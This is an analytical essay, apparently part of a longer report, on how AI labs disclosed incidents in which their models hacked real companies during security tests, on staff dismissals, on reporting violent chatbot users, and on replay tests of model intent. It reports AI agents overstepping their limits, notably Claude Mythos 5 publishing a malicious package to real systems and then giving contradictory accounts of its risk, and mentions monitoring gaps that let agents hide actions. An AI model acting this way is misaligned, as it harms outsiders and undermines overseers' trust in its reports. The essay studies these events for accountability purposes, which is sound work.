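Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained of late disclosure. He said OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government that one of its agents had gotten into a government health statistics portal in June. Some of the delay may have been because OpenAI was slow to notice the incident, rather than reluctant to disclose it.

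### Anthropic went looking

Anthropic began searching its own test records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents. On Monday it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July.

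Anthropic's disclosure was riskier than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic was telling potential plaintiffs about break-ins they might never have discovered. But Anthropic also had something to gain. In its statement, it commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other labs to search too, then listed differences between the two companies' incidents, most of which favored Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had found its cases by searching for them, and its models had reached the internet through an open path instead of breaking out.

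Anthropic described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", an inquiry that looks for the causes of an incident rather than for someone to blame. That may help its engineers speak frankly, but the victims' lawyers can still try to assign blame.

In September Anthropic corrected the July account. It added the fourth incident and withdrew its claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written, and attributed the mistake partly to wanting to disclose quickly. Readers who saw only the July version got a more favorable picture of the models than Anthropic now thinks is accurate.

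ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported the fourth incident after one of its researchers had resigned over safety. Staff had already found the incident in August, so the resignation can't have led to its discovery, but it may have added to the pressure to publish.

### Meta and Google answered reporters

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The Information reported the story first, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. A spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026).

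The admission drew criticism. A Senate letter to Meta (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) described misconfigurations with testing partners as "unacceptable" and included a request for federal disclosure obligations. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that the developers would lose business.

Google took the longest to disclose its incident publicly. Its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during one of Irregular's tests, and Irregular told Google in late July. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). The company had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but thought public disclosure unnecessary because the model did no damage and stopped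 once it identified the systems as real.

Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to attack it, and these three companies hadn't. Irregular partly supported Google. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes its spokesperson calling the case "the same issue that was already reported". That fairly describes the fault in the test, but the public didn't know that there were three more victims or that another developer's model was involved.

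| Company | Who noticed first | What prompted the public statement | Time from learning to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | Its own decision | A few days |
| OpenAI | The victim, though OpenAI had earlier alerts | The victim's announcement, then its own investigation | One day after finding the link |
| Anthropic | Its own search | OpenAI's disclosure | Six days for the first three incidents |
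| Meta | Probably Irregular | A news report | Probably one to two weeks |
| Google | Irregular | A reporter's questions | About seven weeks |

The two entries for Meta are guesses, based on Irregular's statement that it notified all the relevant labs in late July.

### Why they spoke

OpenAI's disclosure is the easiest to explain, because the company had little hope of preventing the news from coming out. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and law enforcement already knew about the attack. OpenAI could still hope to choose how the news was worded.

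The economic condition for reporting supports the same point. With no regulator's penalty in either case, a lab expects to lose less by disclosing an incident if L < g × M, where L is the loss from disclosing, g is the chance of discovery, and M is the loss from being found out. If M is one and a half times L, disclosing is better once the chance of discovery exceeds two-thirds. OpenAI was surely above that threshold on 20 July. Anthropic may have been well below it on 24 July, when the victims it later reached hadn't noticed anything.

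Anthropic attributes its disclosure to a competitor's example, and the timing fits. Anthropic could have learned from OpenAI's statement what to look for, and the statement could also have made admitting such an incident less risky, because Anthropic would no longer be the first developer to do so. Knowing what to look for would have mattered even to a company that didn't fear the consequences, so the order of events alone doesn't show that fear had been holding Anthropic back.

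The most useful comparison is between Anthropic and Google. Both used Irregular, had models that reached real companies through the same kind of fault, and knew of OpenAI's example. No law is known to have required either company to tell the public. Yet Anthropic published within a week, while Google waited until a reporter became involved, so neither law nor OpenAI's example explains the difference.

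Severity might explain the difference in disclosure between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models had reached a database of real records and published malicious software that ran on strangers' machines, while Google said its model had done no damage. Google may have thought it had nothing to report, much like the hospital staff who didn't count what they saw as harm. A company that sets its own threshold for reporting can stay silent without feeling that it is hiding anything. The draft rules of SAFE, the proposed industry exchange, would have counted unauthorised access as an incident whether or not the model stopped.

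It is harder to tell whether reputation or conviction motivated the disclosures. Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, so a frank admission may help its reputation more than it would help Google's. The best evidence for conviction is that Anthropic searched for incidents at all, since by Arlen's argument a firm facing liability would avoid looking. Its September correction is also evidence, because it made Anthropic look worse. But METR, the independent evaluator, was about to receive the same transcripts, so Anthropic could not have counted on keeping the fourth incident secret. I don't think any of these disclosures proves conviction, though it would be odd if conviction played no part.

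### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can only disclose what their staff are willing to tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of the researchers who had pushed hardest for outside scrutiny. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had argued for an industry agreement to keep models' reasoning readable, and Jasmine Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

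OpenAI started investigating a leak after The Information published a story on 1 September about the design of its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

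OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. A note from its research leaders, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was.

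The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

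Wang's case bears most directly on non-punitive reporting. She says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. If that is the whole story, OpenAI dismissed her for an error she had reported herself, which a just culture is supposed to prevent. But OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which implies that it dismissed her for some other reason.

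### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang, who worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This is second-hand testimony from people in a dispute with the company, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it. Nobody has published a count of concerns raised at OpenAI before and after October.

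The firings could still have a chilling effect, whoever is right. An engineer deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question doesn't know what the three did, only that they talked to evaluators and lost their jobs. If OpenAI had explained which act led to the firings, others could avoid it and keep talking to evaluators. Without an explanation, the safe choice is to say less about everything. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the clarity of those rules a key early test.

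The law offers little help here, because California's whistleblower protections don't cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

When an evaluator can read a company's transcripts, disclosure depends less on what the company chooses to say. This access raises g in the condition above. Anthropic's fourth incident is a small example, since staff found it only because they were collecting transcripts for METR.

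Anthropic went furthest, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. It has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged material. The exclusion of privileged material could matter a good deal after an incident, because companies often investigate through their lawyers.

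Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or remove them.

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher inside the company. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

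In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may see material such as model checkpoints, training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

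The terms for talking to staff are the weak point. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

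So the assessors can find things in the records that no employee dared to mention, but employees can't report to the assessors confidentially. Unlike a pilot who writes to NASA, an OpenAI engineer who writes to Apollo without approval can expect OpenAI to hear about it. Six weeks earlier, the company had dismissed three people in a dispute over outside contacts.

### The cases nobody has heard about

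After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Four developers are still too few to show how often companies disclose, and the sample is skewed because it excludes any company that kept an incident secret.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Anthropic's case shows that a company will sometimes search for incidents and publish them without any immunity, even when the victims haven't noticed. A company can also know about a break-in for weeks and tell only the victims and the authorities, as Google did. The public learned of that break-in from a newspaper, and without the newspaper's report Google would appear to have had no incidents.

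Irregular could supply part of the data needed to calculate how often developers disclose incidents before reporters ask. Three of the developers it notified in late July are publicly known, and only Anthropic published before reporters asked, an apparent rate of one in three. If Irregular also notified two developers that have said nothing, the true rate is one in five. An anonymous count of the developers it notified would show how many stayed silent about this fault, but not how many incidents went unnoticed elsewhere.

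## When a flagged conversation suggests that a user means harm

AI companies also flag their users' conversations, and sometimes have to decide whether to tell the police about one. The user may have done nothing yet, so the decision depends on what the company thinks they intend to do. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. It did not contact the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

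### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account after the user described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI hasn't published the conversations, so outsiders can't check that claim.

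The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. But a family or a mental health service may be able to do more with eight months' warning than with a day's, and a strict imminence test rules out early warnings.

OpenAI rarely made referrals, typically about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. At a meeting in summer 2025, staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referral. Investigators wanted to refer far more users, while the legal team wanted to give users more privacy. OpenAI argued against referring too many users, saying that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

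OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that reviewers now accept that a dangerous user may never mention a target, means or timing, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an "imminent and credible risk", so the change is that reviewers now need less evidence to conclude that there is one. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, Fortune (2026) reported.

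In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have adopted them before the attack. If it did, rereading the accounts it had banned under the old criteria might have identified this one in time, but the letter doesn't mention such a search. A company that changes its threshold should probably apply the new one to old flags too, starting with those its reviewers disagreed about.

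### What the ban did

Banning the account was a penalty. It stopped the user from misusing that account, but it also meant that OpenAI staff could no longer see whether the violent scenarios were fading or turning into a plan.

The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public, so what the user wrote there didn't change the company's view of the risk. OpenAI gave the second account to the police, but nobody has published its contents, so the public doesn't know whether it contained a clearer warning.

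Splitting a person's history in this way can make each part look less serious. In 2024, a teenager who had been referred three times to the government's anti-terrorism programme murdered three girls in Southport, England. The home secretary told Parliament in the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026) that officials had considered each referral individually when they should have seen a growing risk.

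OpenAI could have left the account open and kept watching it, but then it would have knowingly kept providing a chatbot to someone it considered dangerous. It could also have banned the user and set a date to check whether they had returned and whether to reconsider a referral. OpenAI says it doesn't report most of the users it bans for violence. It considers these users too dangerous to serve, but perhaps nobody else knows about them.

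### Why most flagged users will harm nobody

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 50 million users, ten of whom will commit a serious attack in the next year. An automated flag catches nine of the ten and wrongly picks out one in 10,000 of the rest. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and decide which users to refer to the police. They clear 98% of the harmless flagged users if the threshold for referral is strict, and 90% if it is loose.

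| Group | Attackers | Harmless users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 49,999,990 | 1 in 5 million |
| Flagged automatically | 9 | 5,000 | 1 in 557 |
| Referred under a strict threshold | 8 | 100 | about 1 in 14 |
| Referred under a loose threshold | 9 | 500 | about 1 in 57 |

Attackers are rare, like the break-ins in Anthropic's transcripts, so even a very accurate flag mostly produces false alarms. Human review helps a lot, but even under the strict threshold, the police would investigate about 12 harmless people for each attacker.

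Moving to the loose threshold finds one more attacker and sends the police to 400 more harmless people. If the police can stop one in four of the attackers they hear about, they make 1,600 extra visits for each attack prevented. Many people would accept this to save several lives, but they might not if the visits often went badly, or if people with violent thoughts stopped confiding in any chatbot that might report them. OpenAI has accepted a similar argument against reporting suicidal users. To protect their privacy, it directed them to crisis lines and didn't report them to the police, according to Mint's *Think twice before typing!* in September 2025.

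Attackers are certainly rare among AI users, though their number is unknown. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the public inquiry into the Southport murders reviewed a list of more than 30 cases in which AI had assisted in mass-casualty attacks, involving eleven models. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users.

### What makes intent more likely

A detail in a conversation is good evidence of intent if attackers mention it much more often than novelists, angry people and frightened people do. Suppose that half of the nine flagged attackers name a real target and a date, but only one in 200 of the 5,000 harmless users does. That leaves four or five attackers and 25 harmless users, so the chance that a flagged user is an attacker rises from 0.2% to about 15% if the user names both. But requiring both would miss the other half of the attackers, which is the problem OpenAI was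 trying to fix when it loosened its criteria.

| Sign | Why it raises the risk | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A named target | The user has chosen a real person or place | Anger at someone, or a story based on them |
| Means | The user could carry out the threat | Legal gun ownership, or research |
| Timing | The user has moved from a wish to a plan | A deadline in a story |
| Persistence | Passing anger usually fades | A long game, or thoughts the user never acts on |

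A case in Florida had most of these signs. In 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had written that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month and had described the places she often went, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story. An officer who read two months of his messages saw repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting.

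The police then found evidence outside the chats, because the woman had saved many of his harassing messages. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but he was already harassing her, so the referral helped a real victim either way. Counting only attackers, as in the invented example, understates what referrals can achieve.

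A Texas teenager whose case OpenAI staff debated showed several of the same signs. Mint reports that he spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. He called it a fantasy, and ChatGPT played along. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't prove the decision was right, because even someone with a one-in-ten chance of carrying out an attack probably wouldn't do it.

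To judge what a user meant, the police need the whole transcript, including ChatGPT's replies. If the model proposed the next step in a violent story and the user agreed, that is weaker evidence of intent than if the user had proposed it. Yet in the Florida case the police received only the man's own messages. The lawyer for a Brazilian farmer, whom OpenAI also reported to the FBI, complains of the same thing, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans over two months to kill his son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days. The lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty.

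### The lawsuit over a duty to warn

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), the lawsuit is the 38th case about the attack in that court. The plaintiffs want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response, health care and a new school, among other costs.

The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). O'Leary's letter mentions the human review but no such recommendation. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI had not answered them when the province sued. The company had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

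The province's main claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 ruling by California's Supreme Court. A patient had told a psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or calling the police.

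No court has extended this duty to an AI company. A therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge danger, while OpenAI's reviewers had only a stranger's messages. The public doesn't know whether those messages identified a target. But unlike a phone company, which only carries messages, OpenAI had staff who read them and considered them serious enough for a ban.

The province also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. It argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." A call might have, but the therapist in *Tarasoff* did alert the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Before the Southport attack, police had responded to five calls to the attacker's home.

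Canadian law is no clearer. The Canadian lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer notes that people who control a source of danger can owe a duty to warn, but that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company does. British Columbia sharply limits what families can recover when a child is killed, which may be one reason the families sued in California.

Global News reports in *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* that Canada's privacy law lets companies tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm but doesn't require them to. OpenAI's privacy policy also allowed such disclosures, as Tom's Hardware notes in *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

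In February 2026 the federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. No reporting duty appears to have followed. In September, British Columbia's attorney general was still asking federal ministers to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable for crimes that arise from their technology, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. California's SB 53 wouldn't be a useful model because its threshold is too high to cover an attack like this one.

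### Whether the law should require a report

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, worries that a lower, mandatory threshold would harm privacy. He argues in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference between an email and a chatbot conversation. From what he had heard, he thought OpenAI's approach sounded quite reasonable.

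OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read the ones it flags, so the comparison with email is weaker than it looks. A duty to report would turn monitoring that a company already does under its own rules into a source of information for the police. This is a serious objection if the threshold for reporting is low, since most of the people reported would be harmless.

Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, told Global News that a threshold below "imminent" would stigmatise people and create false positives, while one set too high would miss real threats. In the invented example, the loose threshold would catch an attacker whom the strict one misses, but it would also lead to reports on five times as many harmless people.

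The best argument for a legal duty is that a company shouldn't set this threshold alone, because it has its own interests to protect and other people bear the risk. Jones and Jones reported for Reuters that the victims' families allege OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because a referral would have exposed how many violent conversations ChatGPT has and endangered the company's stock market listing. This is unproven, but a company could underestimate a danger to strangers even without such a motive. A clear duty would also help employees who want to make a referral, because they could point to a rule instead of persuading their managers.

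Geist and supporters of a duty agree on transparency. He thinks companies should explain their standards without a minister having to summon them. If they refuse, he thinks a law could require them to do so or set a national standard.

### More reports or less looking

A company that could be sued for not reporting a flagged user might report almost everyone it flags. Suppose, in the example, that reporting a user costs the company $500 in staff time, and an attack by a user it flagged but didn't report costs it $50 million in damages. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the chance that a user will attack is more than one in 100,000. The chance is far higher than that for every flagged user, so the company would report all 5,009 and leave the police to sort through them.

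The company could also stop flagging. If it is liable only for attackers it knew about, this would remove the risk of paying damages and save the $2.5 million it would otherwise spend on referrals. Arlen identified the same problem in firms that monitor their employees. Brian McQuinn, who researches AI and conflict at the University of Regina, saw the same attitude in social media companies that cut their safety teams, telling Global News, "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible."

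British Columbia's lawsuit could encourage both responses. Its main claim depends on OpenAI's reviewers having read the conversations. It also accuses OpenAI of publicly committing to detect and refer threats and then doing so carelessly. A competitor that hadn't read its users' conversations or made such a commitment would be harder to sue on either ground, though it could still face the province's claim that the product itself was unsafe.

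So far, OpenAI's referrals have increased. Rijo reports more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than 25 times the old yearly rate. No court had ruled against OpenAI, so a legal duty can't explain the rise. The looser criteria probably explain some of it, and the lawsuits, better detection and growth in the number of users may also have contributed. OpenAI says the referrals have disrupted violent plots, but hasn't said how many led to arrests or were mistaken.

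There is also no sign that OpenAI is looking less for users who mean harm. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return. But OpenAI is under unusual scrutiny, and a smaller company could quietly choose to look less.

The reporting of child sexual abuse material is a partial comparison. US law requires online services to report this material once they know about it, but not to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per month as its recent referrals for violence. So a duty that depends on knowledge doesn't always stop a company from looking. But software can recognise known abuse images, and possessing them is a crime whatever the user plans to do next. Violent conversations are much more ambiguous, and reporting large numbers of them could make the few that matter harder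 to find. A YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry that British authorities would be "inundated" if the site reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*.

A law could discourage both responses by judging how a company handled a flag instead of what the user later did. It could protect a company that followed a published standard and recorded its reasons, even if its decision turned out to be wrong, and penalise one that made no reasonable effort to look. This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's lower fine for firms that monitor themselves properly. An outside body would have to check a sample of the flags the company didn't report, as well as those it did.

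Setting the standard would also require knowing what happened to the people companies reported or banned. McQuinn wants companies to say whether anyone followed up on users they removed for threatening violence. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could include some of this information, but the company hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or referrals for each country.

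## How to test whether a model meant harm

When a company flags an action by one of its own models, it can rerun the model from the point just before the action, change one detail and see whether the model does the same thing again. Nobody can run this test on a user. The model has no memory of the first attempt, so the company can repeat the test hundreds of times.

A company can't fine or dismiss a model, but the reason for the model's action still determines what the company should fix. Under California's SB 53, the reason can also determine whether the company has to report the event.

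### Four explanations for one deletion

Suppose the hosting firm's agent deleted the customer's invoices. Any of four faults could have produced the same log entry, and preventing each would have required a different change.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A faulty tool gave the agent the wrong folder | Repairing the tool |
| Misread instructions | The agent took "old files" to include the customer's folder | Naming the folders that are off limits |
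| Recklessness | The agent saw signs that the folder was live and went ahead | Proof that the folder was live, but not a mere sign of it |
| Intent | The agent wanted the invoices gone | Getting rid of the invoices some other way |

More than one explanation can apply, since an agent may misread an instruction and also ignore signs of the mistake. A repair deals with a malfunction, and a clearer prompt deals with a misreading. Recklessness and intent are faults in the model itself and are likely to recur in other tasks.

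### What it means to intend an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. This definition doesn't rely on what a model feels, if it feels anything.

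Suppose that freeing disk space is worth 10 points to the hosting firm's agent and running the deletion subtracts 1 (the figures are invented). Deleting the folder is then worth 9 points, and leaving it alone is worth nothing. If something else were going to free the space anyway, leaving the folder alone would be worth 10 points, so the agent would not delete it. This means the agent intended to free the space. If instead a disk fault were going to ruin the invoices anyway, but the ruined files would still take up space, leaving the folder alone would still be worth nothing. The agent would still delete it, so losing the invoices was a side effect.

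People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the other action as good as the one taken.

An agent also intends the steps it takes towards its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off. It intends to stay on, although its only final goal is the coffee. An agent can likewise intend to defeat a monitor without wanting to cause harm. In the earlier example of the deleted monitoring log, the developer could rerun the task after telling the agent that the monitor was already off. If the agent then left the log alone, it had probably been trying to defeat the monitor in the first run. If it deleted the log anyway, it was more likely clearing disk space.

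Under this definition, someone can knowingly cause a side effect without intending it. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, he doesn't intend to destroy the car. The law has a broader notion, "indirect intent", which includes side effects that are almost certain. A model found not to have intended some harm may therefore still have known about it and gone ahead.

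Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man didn't intend that death. Similarly, a model that really believed a company was simulated would not have intended to attack a real one, so investigators have to find out whether it believed this.

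### Changing the prompt

Nobody can read a model's values directly, so Ward and colleagues change the prompt to say that an outcome is already guaranteed and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

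The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. One explanation is that GPT-4 hadn't connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Another is that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user after all. Under both explanations, the added sentence affected GPT-4 by naming C-4, not only by guaranteeing that the user knew how to make it. A control would help, such as a prompt that names C-4 without claiming that the user already knows how to make it.

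### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation

Anthropic used edited replays on a larger scale in September 2026 to assess its models' break-ins during security tests. The results led it to withdraw its July claim that the models had believed they were in a simulation.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company, and according to the prompt it had no internet access. It found that it did have access, and decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python software is installed from. It had some reason to try this, because a document in the exercise described a user at the company who regularly installed a package that nobody had registered there. Anthropic is unsure whether this was an intended solution. Either way, publishing the package exposed real systems to it, although the model kept describing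 the internet as simulated in its chain of thought.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it was working on a real system. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the session in isolation, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the session itself, the model clearly read the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in 27%. Part of this gap is to be expected, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and didn't show them the earlier context, including the prompt's claim about internet access. But the model kept relying on that claim through a long series of outputs that contradicted it.

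Next, Anthropic restarted the session at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the network was real, such as certificate details. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, the same as before. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, since a model that acted because it believed it was in a simulation should have acted less often when that belief weakened.

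When Anthropic made a blunter edit, inserting a line stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. An agent that wanted to harm outsiders would have carried on, so this counts against that intent. It also partly supports the July account, since the model treated real targets differently once it had no room for doubt. But the mere possibility of harming real people didn't deter it, which points to recklessness.

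The effect of reminding the model of the rules wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then let the model take a few more turns before the harmful action.

| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

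Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction. The session included almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

### What the model said when asked

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400.

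It also admitted possible harm more often when the question was described as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13%). This may mean that the model plays down its concerns to operators. But the effect is small, and Anthropic found that rewording a question could change the answers, so this difference is a weak basis for accusing the model of lying.

The model's answers under further questioning are more revealing. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without new evidence. Admitting a chance of harm and insisting that everything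 is simulated contradict each other, so at least one of these answers can't be an honest report.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these one tool picked up a signal that the environment was real. The tool can produce made-up descriptions, so Anthropic treats this result only as weak support for its other findings.

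### Two models with different faults

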